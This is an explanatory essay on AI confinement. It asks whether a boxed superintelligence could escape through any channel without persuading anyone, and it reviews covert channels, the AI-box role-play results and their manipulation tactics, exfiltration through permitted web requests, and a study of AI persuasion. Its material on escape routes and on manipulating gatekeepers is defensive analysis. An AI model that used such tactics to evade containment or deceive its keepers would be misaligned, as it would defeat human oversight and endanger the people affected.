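# Could a confined superintelligence escape without persuading anyone?

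## The claim that any channel to the outside is enough

AI confinement means running an AI on hardware and software set up so that the AI affects the world only through channels its keepers chose. Writers on AI risk call this setup a box. They mostly debate whether any box could hold a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In this debate, a channel is any causal path by which events inside the box change something outside it, whether or not anyone intended it. A screen that an engineer reads is a channel, and so is a processor's heat if something nearby can detect it.

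The word "confinement" comes from computer security. IAI's *The AI containment problem* recounts that in 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed what he called the confinement problem, which is how to run a program so that it can pass information only to the program that called it. One obstacle is the covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody built it for communication. For instance, a program that controls a cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code. Partial remedies include air gaps, which leave a computer with no network connection to the outside, and sandboxes, which are software environments meant to stop a program from affecting anything beyond them.

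### The box and its gatekeeper

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine superhuman machines, study their output and use it safely. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the simplest version of this proposal, in which the hardware is sealed except for one communications channel to the original programmers, and the AI stays inside until they believe it is safe. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the confined AI and can release it. Yudkowsky argued that a mind well above the human level would persuade the gatekeeper to release it, however good the seal. By then he had played the AI in two role-plays meant to show this.

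In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore ask whether the keepers can stop the AI from interacting with the world, and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out. The role-plays concern the second question, while the any-channel claim is about the first. People who hold that claim think the keepers would fail to contain the AI even if nobody ever agreed to open the box.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished physical from informational containment. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains the distinction using three parts of an AI system: a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it, and an actuator that acts on the world. Physical containment encloses the machine and leaves it only a few chosen actuators. But the builders may overlook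 a path out, such as the radio waves a processor can generate just by moving electrons around, so the enclosure may need a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks them. Informational containment restricts what information flows in and out. In the extreme case, the AI receives questions by teletype and answers only "yes" or "no".

Each kind of confinement leaves open a channel that the other closes. A Faraday cage blocks radio signals but not a harmful sentence on the screen, and a yes/no teletype restricts what the system can write but does not block radio signals. Bostrom doubted that even the two together could isolate a system perfectly, because any interaction with a human compromises the isolation. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarise him as saying that the AI must interact with the world to be useful, so its keepers cannot simply end the interaction.

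The teletype also shows why bandwidth matters. Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per second or, for a single answer, in total. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes up 24,000. An oracle could give either kind of answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

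### Three statements of the claim

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge answered Drexler, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves confined to their house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the readers would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

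At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thought pass in about five minutes on the masters' clock, and a question that takes the masters ten seconds to type arrives over nearly four months of the prisoner's time. The prisoner can think far more about each message, but the extra speed doesn't let the messages carry more. The argument therefore still needs a channel wide enough for advice, and masters who act on it. Vinge called this speeded-up human mind "weak superhumanity". He contrasted it with a mind that is better in kind, arguing that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never produce a human insight. He thought the stronger sort was the better guide to the future, in which case the house example would understate the jailers' problem.

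Yudkowsky later made a stronger claim, with a condition. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In point 2, he states without hedging that "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would be enough for a sufficiently intelligent AI. Starting from such a channel, it could easily gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. He gives no figure for "medium", and in his example the AI orders proteins by e-mail after starting with access to the Internet, a very wide channel that reaches many useful things. In point 10, he makes a more tentative claim about narrower channels, writing that being able to produce outputs that humans look at is "probably" sufficient for a mind much smarter than theirs.

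The words "any channel" do appear in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On the page *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* they argue that an AI can use any channel through which it affects the world to do things people don't like. In their example, the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and its keepers hope to get miraculous technology through her. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, which in effect gives the AI arms and legs. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a smart enough AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but they say that people who take this to be their argument have misunderstood it. Their "more general" point is that any AI with enough influence to be useful also has enough to be dangerous. They also find the idea of confining an AI quaint, because AI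 companies now work hard to connect their systems to the internet.

The three texts differ in what the AI achieves and what it needs to achieve it. Vinge's prisoner escapes, given limited data and a lot of time. The AI in *AGI Ruin* gains overwhelming power, given a medium-bandwidth channel. The AI that talks to Alice can do harm through any channel. The full any-channel claim is that a sufficiently capable AI can turn any usable channel into escape and then power, without needing direct persuasion. This combines the loosest condition on the channel with the largest outcome, and none of the three texts argues for exactly that combination. The full claim is still the one to test, because only it would make boxes hopeless whatever their design.

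### What has to be true

The claim rests on three premises:

1. The AI can learn enough about the world, including the hardware it runs on and whatever sits at the far end of its channel.
2. Its output reaches something it can steer. This gives it a foothold, a first resource outside the box such as a computer, an account, money or a person working for pay.
3. It can grow that foothold into power.

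An AI trained on terabytes of Internet text has done much of its learning before anyone confines it, as Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin*. Its keepers could try to train it on less. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* asks whether that would limit the AI's influence, and starts from a much-criticised theorem, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. On this view, an AI that knows nothing of its surroundings should be bad at steering them. It is harder to say how little data it would need to steer them well. Yudkowsky notes that a single bit can rule out at most half the probability spread over all hypotheses. Twenty well-chosen bits, however, can in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones.

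The design of the box matters most for whether the AI gains a foothold. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. Confinement keeps that set small, and a foothold enlarges it. Whether any action in the small set can lead to a larger one depends on what the keepers have connected to the channel, not only on the channel's bandwidth. For example, the same one-bit channel could decide a chess player's next move or open a valve in a chemical plant.

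An AI can escape without becoming powerful, or become powerful without escaping. A program that copies itself to a rented server has escaped, but it controls only that server, and only until the next bill is due. The AI that talks to Alice never leaves its box, but it may become very powerful if her company builds everything it designs. The difference affects what people can do about it. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought that people could pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would stop Alice's AI, but not anything her company had already built, or an AI with copies on other people's machines.

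*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a rogue AI would also have to rely on humans for physical work until robots are as dexterous and common as people. Some sceptics see this dependence as one of several checkpoints at which humanity could still intervene, along with the AI's need for a fully automated economy, its lack of access to weapons of mass destruction, and the off switch. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds these checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could manipulate existing economic systems, hack its way to weapons, and tie itself so closely into power grids and finance that switching it off would disrupt society. These replies are persuasive if the AI already operates widely in the world, but they do much less to explain how an AI with a single rented server would reach that position.

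All three premises must be true together, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives the first premise 80%, and each later one 80% given those before it, should give the whole argument about 51%. But several routes lead to the same end, which makes the conclusion more likely because the keepers have to block every one. *AGI Ruin* lists some in point 3: the AI's makers authorise it to build a dangerous device, it pays a human to put the ingredients together, it builds something smarter than itself on hacked machines, or it manipulates people over any two-way channel. Only the last depends on unusual power over human minds.

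### What counts as persuasion

Direct persuasion means using argument, appeal or manipulation to get a person who knows they are dealing with the AI to release or serve it. Much of what a confined AI might do with people falls outside that definition, though sometimes only narrowly.

Paying a stranger is one example. In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, the person who mixes the ingredients doesn't know that an AI is behind the request. Yudkowsky writes that the AI "bribes/persuades" this person, so some persuasion may be involved, but only the ordinary kind needed to hire someone by e-mail.

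Supplying a design that people build for their own reasons is a more borderline case. Alice knows where her instructions come from and follows them because she wants the technology, so the AI need not win her over to its own aims. Yudkowsky drew the line in the same place in his 2002 rules for the role-plays. Under those rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device has not released the AI, even though a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. Alice does have to trust the blueprint enough to build it, and the AI's account of what the device does may be false. Whether this deception about the product succeeds depends largely on how well she can check the work.

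An AI that finds a software flaw in its sandbox can act outside the sandbox without anyone's agreement. Even permitted connections can carry more information than they seem to. The 2002 rules mention "input-only" access to the Internet by GET commands, which browsers use to fetch pages. The AI composes the address in each request, so it can send information out as well as read it. Yudkowsky did not count permission for this access as a release either.

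"The AI cannot persuade anyone" is ambiguous. It may mean that the AI tries and fails. A superintelligence is by definition better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so on this reading either persuasion is one of the few exceptions, or the limit lies in the listener, because no argument can persuade a guard who has resolved to refuse. Such an AI could still hire people, since someone who does a routine job for money needs little persuading.

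The phrase may instead mean that the keepers allow no conversation. The AI would still have its talents, and once it has an e-mail account outside the box, it can use them on everybody except the guards. The rule therefore protects people only until the AI gets access to the outside.

Or it may mean that the AI is only as persuasive as a gifted human. It could then do what recruiters, salespeople and swindlers do, in as many conversations at once as its hardware allows. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that this already underestimates AI in written conversation. An escape that would work even for an AI with no gift for persuasion best supports the any-channel claim, while one that needs superhuman charm, even if the AI uses it only on strangers, supports a weaker claim.

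### The opposing view

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Containment Verification* (2026) argues similarly that if an AI can act only by choosing from a short fixed list, and the running code matches its specification, greater intelligence gives it no additional actions. This guarantee does not hold for an interface that accepts arbitrary commands. Luuk adds that superintelligence does not by itself imply a usable flaw in every complex system. The AI must find the flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before the defenders respond, and these conditions vary between systems.

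Eight kinds of case test the premises. What an AI could infer from a narrow input concerns the premise about learning. Three kinds concern the foothold: signals from sealed computers, the agents that left their test environments in 2026, and machines that only answer questions. The protein order concerns the step from foothold to power. The role-plays and the measured contests of persuasion help show how much an AI loses when it cannot persuade someone to let it out, and several attempted proofs concern whether anyone can settle the question for all boxes at once.

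## The AI-box experiments, in which people played the AI and its guard

In the AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. They talk by text until the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI or time runs out. Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002 because people who proposed boxing an AI kept telling him that once they had made up their minds, nothing a transhuman AI (one well above human level) might say could move them. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* he recalls that he finally offered a bet in which he would play the AI and pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

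Michael Wiik, a member of the SL4 mailing list, asked what such experiments could prove. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that they were meant to show that people who felt sure they could resist a transhuman AI were wrong. Someone who has just released a human player can hardly go on saying that no superintelligence could persuade them. One win is enough to show this about one gatekeeper, but it would take much more evidence to show how often trained guards would give way.

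### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the first two games, as a suggested protocol based on how they had gone. The players agree on a minimum time, which was two hours in his own games. The AI's player can lose before then only by conceding, and may continue afterwards for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including simply refusing or stepping out of character, but may not leave before the minimum time is up.

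The AI's player may promise or threaten anything inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can reply "here it is", and both treat the cure as real. Outside the story, the player may not offer money or make threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately. According to the rules summarized in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count as a win. Neither side may reveal the conversation unless both consent.

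Wiik had objected that the AI's player might lie, starting with a false promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on what breaks the rules, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends a message announcing the release. In another message, he contrasted the experiment with ordinary role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance of winning. If the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, he wrote, that would have been "a fair answer to the question".

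### The results

These results come from the players' own accounts and cover the two people who reported their games most fully. The third column shows how much money the gatekeeper gave up by releasing the AI.

| AI's player | Gatekeeper | Cost of a release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell, 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean, 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three later challengers | Thousands of dollars each | One release, then two refusals |
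| Tuxedage | MixedNuts, 2013 | Not stated | Refused |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic, 2013 | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei, 2013 | $750 | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous, 2013 | $750 | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous, 2013 | Not stated | Released |

Yudkowsky's second gatekeeper knew that the first had let him out, said this proved nothing, and then let him out too. People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He thought these challengers were curious rather than sincerely convinced that they could resist a transhuman AI, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

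Justin Corwin played a much longer series, which Bloom and Multicore put at 26 games. They report that the games had no time limit, that Corwin approached the gatekeepers himself, and that he won many of the games but not all. A commenter on Tuxedage's post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* seems to remember the same series, but called the memory "extremely fallible". In the commenter's account, everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who considered AI research immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. If the memory is right, the best defence was to stop weighing the arguments, which is hard for a keeper who wants to use the AI's answers.

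Tuxedage, who posted on the rationality forum LessWrong, left the most detailed account of how a person playing the AI wins. He disliked that the standard rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, so he required gatekeepers to read and respond, and banned them from doing anything else during the game. Before playing SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper, Tuxedage looked into his opponent's personality, moral views and opinions about AI. He then scripted 30 to 40 lines of attack, from logical argument to emotional blackmail, expecting to have time for seven or eight at most. He delivered them fast enough to keep SoundLogic from thinking any of them through. SoundLogic had put his chance of losing at 1%, or 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. He gave in before Tuxedage had used the tactics he was saving for last.

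Tuxedage then lost two games under harder conditions. Alexei feared that the AI's player could win easily by inventing facts about the imaginary world, so Tuxedage let him decide those facts. If the AI argued that people died every day it stayed confined, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody died. He held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, then had to leave. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, lasted five hours, using Tuxedage's published advice to recognise his tactics and deceive him in turn. Both gatekeepers said they had come close to losing. Alexei, who had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely one is to be persuaded. Yudkowsky had designed the game to make this point.

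Tuxedage won a later game as the AI, which brought his record in that role to two wins in five games. He also won his only game as gatekeeper, by persuading the person playing the AI to give up and stay in the box.

Language models have also played roles in the game. In a session from October 2025, a model was told in its prompt that it was in a sandbox and that its main goal was to speed up the deployment of AI. In another session, a model refused to play an investigator questioning an AI that secretly wanted to escape, objecting that this was an exercise in persuasion. Such a refusal reflects what the model's developers trained it to decline and doesn't measure how well it could persuade. Controlled studies of AI persuasion measure that ability much better.

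### How far to trust the results

Nobody outside the games can read most of the transcripts. Yudkowsky kept his winning argument secret because he expected readers to say it would not have worked on them. A reader of Tuxedage's post defended the secrecy, arguing that a skilled player would have chosen different arguments for a different gatekeeper. That is a fair point about how readers react, but secrecy also hides what kind of argument won. A win would be informative if the AI's player used an appeal that a real AI could make, but much less so if the gatekeeper had decided that announcing a release would make the public take AI risk seriously. The rules forbid the AI's player from using that second argument, but only the players know whether it came up.

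Garret suggested on LessWrong that the likeliest explanation was a bribe, in which the AI's player sends the gatekeeper $500 and promises another $500 for announcing the AI's release. Garret also called secret protocols "anathema to science". Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone and insists that he won "the hard way". Tuxedage had his earlier gatekeeper read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirm that nobody had broken the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. Both checkers belonged to the same small community, so their checks were not independent. Still, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage published losses that embarrassed them, so wholesale fraud is unlikely and the games probably happened roughly as reported.

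It is hard to generalise from these games. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him, and Tuxedage chose the highest bidders for his two expensive games. Several of these people already took arguments about superintelligence seriously, and one reader of Tuxedage's post wondered whether this made them easier to persuade than the general public. Corwin found his own gatekeepers, so his series might help to answer that, but nobody can say much without a full record of it. It is also unclear how many games people have played. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that there had been "many many" of them and that wins for the AI were "the exception rather than the norm". People have more reason to write up a surprising win than two hours of refusals, so the published win rate probably overstates how often the AI's player succeeds.

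Higher stakes seem to have made the AI less likely to win. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage give the stakes for eight of their ten games. The AI won all three in which a release cost the gatekeeper $40 or less, but only one of the five in which it cost $750 or more. The gatekeeper who lost that game had set out to be indifferent to the money. Four wins spread at random over eight games would include all three low-stakes games only about one time in fourteen. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the later gatekeepers had also read about earlier games and one played under altered rules.

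A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $750, which suggests that they would be harder to persuade. But they could also have far more to gain, because a superintelligence might supply a real cure for cancer, which they could test before deciding, whereas a person playing the AI can offer only an imaginary one.

### Talking to a person, and guarding a prisoner

Every gatekeeper knew there was no AI. *About the AI Box Experiment* objects that the game therefore shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. Posting that message endangers nobody. A gatekeeper may post it because the argument seemed good within the story, or because conceding seemed honest, and still refuse to open a real box.

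SoundLogic's later comments give this objection some support. After "a fair bit of thought", he no longer stood by the release, and he suggested that Tuxedage had induced a temporary phase in which he wanted to let the AI out. Such a phase might last long enough for a real AI to escape. But because it is temporary, a simple defence would be to delay any release until the next day, after the gatekeeper had slept and consulted a colleague. An attack that depends on speed would then be much less likely to work.

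The game can also be harder for the AI player because the gatekeeper knows that the AI is a person. Tuxedage had to spend time drawing the gatekeeper into the story, and one badly chosen argument broke the gatekeeper's immersion. An actual AI would not have to convince anyone that it existed, and its threats and offers could be real. It is not obvious which of these effects is larger.

Prisons are some evidence that ordinary institutions can hold a persuasive mind. A user called Arenamontanus, who credited a colleague with the idea, made the comparison in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. Presumably many prisoners argue for their release, yet few get out that way. Arenamontanus explained that a prisoner faces a system rather than one decision-maker. The system punishes disloyal jailers and checks their decisions, which makes individually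 fallible guards much stronger together, although some prisoners do escape. Byzantine Laser, who started the thread, added that a guard who wants to free a prisoner still has to get past colleagues at the front door who don't. An AI laboratory could copy this by giving control of its outside connections to people who rarely or never talk to the AI. Another user, Decivre, pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without having the keys to their cells.

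This is a good criticism of the box that Yudkowsky's opponents had proposed, in which the people who talk to the AI also decide when it is safe to release. That arrangement is like a parole hearing, where the prisoner is supposed to make a case. An AI whose keepers never intend to release it would be like a prisoner serving life without parole, who has no such hearing. But prisons hold human minds, and their staff have long experience of human tricks. Arenamontanus compared guarding a superintelligence on the basis of known human tactics to chimpanzees building a trap for humans and checking only that a chimpanzee could not escape.

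### A lower bound, and the cost of one loss

Defenders of the game reply that a human player sets only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a machine that reasoned a thousand times faster than a human would be far more socially skilled, because it could think carefully about every reply. Tuxedage's script gave him some of this advantage, because he had done much of his thinking before the game began.

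The bound holds only if persuading a real guard is otherwise no harder than winning the game. Tuxedage could look up his opponent, for instance, while careful keepers would tell a confined AI nothing about its guards. He also faced people who risked at most $750. The games therefore make it more believable that a superintelligence could persuade a lone gatekeeper, but they don't show that it could persuade every gatekeeper under every arrangement. Whether persuasion has a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome is a separate question.

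Defenders also argue that the AI needs to win only once. A real AI might have years to try instead of two hours, and a gatekeeper who usually refuses may not always refuse. Even a low rate of persuasion would therefore defeat a box that depends on one person. If a guard has a 99% chance of holding out on any given day, independently of other days, the chance of holding out for a whole year is 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 2.5%.

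The same arithmetic favours the prison model. If a release needs three guards to agree on the same day, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving way that day, the daily risk falls to one in a million, and the risk over a year to less than one in two thousand. These figures hold only if the guards' decisions are independent. An argument that works on one guard may work on the others, and an AI that can talk to all three may play them against each other. Arenamontanus suggested extending the experiment to test whether an AI could persuade a group of guards to release it. That would be more useful than another game against a single gatekeeper.

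### What the rules leave out

Even a perfect version of the game could not test the any-channel claim. The rules exclude escapes that do not depend on the gatekeeper's decision, because Yudkowsky wanted to measure only direct persuasion. The AI in the game has no processor that could leak radio signals and no software with flaws to exploit, and it cannot hire anyone outside the conversation. The gatekeeper can also accept a blueprint from the AI or let it fetch web pages without this counting as a release.

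A gatekeeper could therefore win the game while letting a real AI escape. The results can neither support nor refute the claim that a superintelligence could escape without persuading anyone. Even if gatekeepers had won every game, an AI might still have escaped through a software flaw, and if they had lost every game, we would still not know whether an AI that could persuade nobody would have another way out. Yudkowsky's usual answer to people who proposed a box had allowed for escape with or without persuasion. He said a superintelligence would persuade them to let it out, if it did not do "something even more creative than that".

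Arenamontanus made a similar point when Decivre proposed taking the keys away from whoever talks to the AI. A person without keys could still run a program on a computer connected to the Internet, follow advice that seems harmless, or build something the AI has designed. Arenamontanus suggested sending the AI's answers to someone other than the questioner. This would make it harder for the AI to work on one person over many conversations, but whoever received the answers would still have to judge whether it was safe to act on them.

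## How persuasive AI is, and whether intelligence removes the limits

The role-plays had a person play the AI, and there were too few of them to show how often a guard would give in. Controlled experiments use real AI systems and thousands of listeners, though these are members of the public rather than guards. The best evidence on this question comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities compared language models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and registered the plan for each before collecting data.

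### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by giving information. They moved opinion by about 13 points.

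Most of the AI's human rivals were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, and everyone else had to use the same ones. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
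|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

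The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments. Measured the same way, the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. No individual did better than the AI. The highest estimate for anyone in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

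In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations to Save the Children, and each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus. Listeners talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

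Most of these effects had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading would not help a guard who had already opened the box, but it suggests that an AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

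### The same AI at human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a constrained AI, whose replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. With these constraints, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

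The constrained AI also had more exchanges per conversation than the debaters, an average of 6.4 against 4.7. Multiplying the average number of exchanges by the length of a reply gives about 350 words per conversation for the constrained AI, 280 for the coached debaters and 1,900 for the unconstrained AI. So word for word, these models were about as persuasive as a champion debater, and they won because they could write several times as much in the same 15 minutes.

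Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuaded people because they contained more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained one about 12. In the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the human and AI conditions. Listeners also rated the constrained AI's arguments as much weaker, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. This evidence is less direct than the main result because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. They also changed length and delay together, so we don't know which mattered more.

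The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had made things up, so they could hardly tell false claims from accurate ones. A guard who relies on noticing the AI's lies therefore needs a way to check its claims.

Keepers could easily impose the same limits on a confined AI by capping the length of its messages and delaying them for a minute or two. The experiment suggests that this would help, but only partly. Under these limits, the AI's lead over champion debaters fell to 0.0, but it still moved its listeners by nearly ten points, so cutting its words by about four fifths removed only about 30% of its effect.

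A much narrower channel might limit persuasion more. The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and between the two AI conditions, each halving of the claims reduced it by about 2.6 points. If that continued, the effect would disappear at around one claim per conversation. This is weak evidence, because the trend is drawn from only two points and nobody tested conversations that short. Still, it fits the common-sense view that a machine limited to "yes" and "no" can't argue much. Such a machine can't explain much either, and keepers who want the design of a new drug must let through far more text than the constrained AI needed to persuade people.

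Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 37 claims to 74 would add only another 2.6 points, and the reader would have to get through them all. An AI couldn't gain complete control over someone just by writing more claims of the same quality. It would need much better messages.

Delaying an AI's messages might even help it find more persuasive words. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom's view that a machine could physically run at least a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, a 92-second delay gives the AI nearly three years of thinking time for each 55-word reply. The AI in the experiment didn't use the delay to think, so we can't tell from the result what it could have done with the time. The disagreement about superhuman persuasion is largely about whether three years of thought could produce 55 words far more effective than a champion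 debater's.

### From an opinion to a forbidden act

Releasing an AI is a single act against instructions, and the average shift in a group's opinions is weak evidence of how likely a guard is to do it. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 swung from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move. Perhaps no guard would release the AI in the first case, but about one in eight might in the second.

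Among listeners who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. This may be less alarming than it looks, because someone who moves from just one side of the midpoint to just the other has not changed very much. These were also ordinary political questions, on which a reasonable person can hold either view and loses nothing by switching.

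A guard would have more reason to hold out than the listeners in these studies. Nobody had told the listeners to resist, trained them to do so, or threatened them with the loss of a job. They had also signed up for online studies. The donation experiment comes closer to a guard's situation because giving money is an act, but it costs little and most people approve of it. Guards would know that they were talking to an AI, but this may not protect them much. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

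A more useful experiment would pay people for refusing to do one specified thing, tell them that an AI will try to change their minds, and count how many give in as the payment rises. The role-plays were roughly like this, but with a handful of players and a human in the AI's role. Measured results show that AI is already better than experts at shifting strangers' opinions in text, but until someone runs this experiment with real AI systems, there is no good estimate of how often AI could get a resolute person to break a rule.

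### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but his example involves a very short message and an act that people resist more than almost any other. A gatekeeper might read thousands of words and be asked only to connect a cable. Cult leaders have brought followers to their deaths, but they usually had years to do it and controlled where the followers lived and whom they met. A confined AI could also have years, but it would not have that control unless its keepers gave it up.

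Besides this limit, Caplan pointed to the off switch in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that runs a podcast. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the usual reply that an AI could have copies of itself on other servers.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, compares the AI to the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cat behaviour for his whole career and still be unable to persuade an unwilling cat to go in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was paralysed, because an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to work through others. In a second version, the burly Albert Einstein can try to grab the cat, but then he is using force rather than intelligence, and the cat might still resist him successfully. Cegłowski also gives the example of the Australian army, which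 failed to defeat emus with machine guns.

The comparison with a cat shows that being much more intelligent doesn't necessarily give one side control over the other. But it leaves out language. A guard, unlike a cat, can understand an offer, a threat or a false report that the building is on fire. Cegłowski anticipated part of this reply and doubted that a vastly superior mind could "think like a human" any better than we can think like a cat. That doubt was reasonable in 2016, but it is harder to maintain now that models trained on human writing can out-argue debating champions. Still, a good grasp of arguments about British policy is far less than a complete understanding of one guard.

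Another argument in the same talk may serve the sceptics better. Cegłowski describes himself as incredibly persuadable and imagines strangers in funny robes arriving at his door with news of an approaching UFO. After an hour, their case seems airtight. The sensible response is to ignore the argument and judge them by their robes. A guard could likewise decide beforehand that a brilliant argument for opening the box is a sign that something has gone wrong. This policy requires no skill in debate, but a cleverer opponent may make it harder to follow, and it covers only requests that the guard recognises as requests to open the box.

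Ernest Davis made a more general objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), accusing Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", including the ability to manipulate people at will. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not run their lives. Davis also thought that an AI that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in manipulating people, so a master manipulator would need to understand human morality well.

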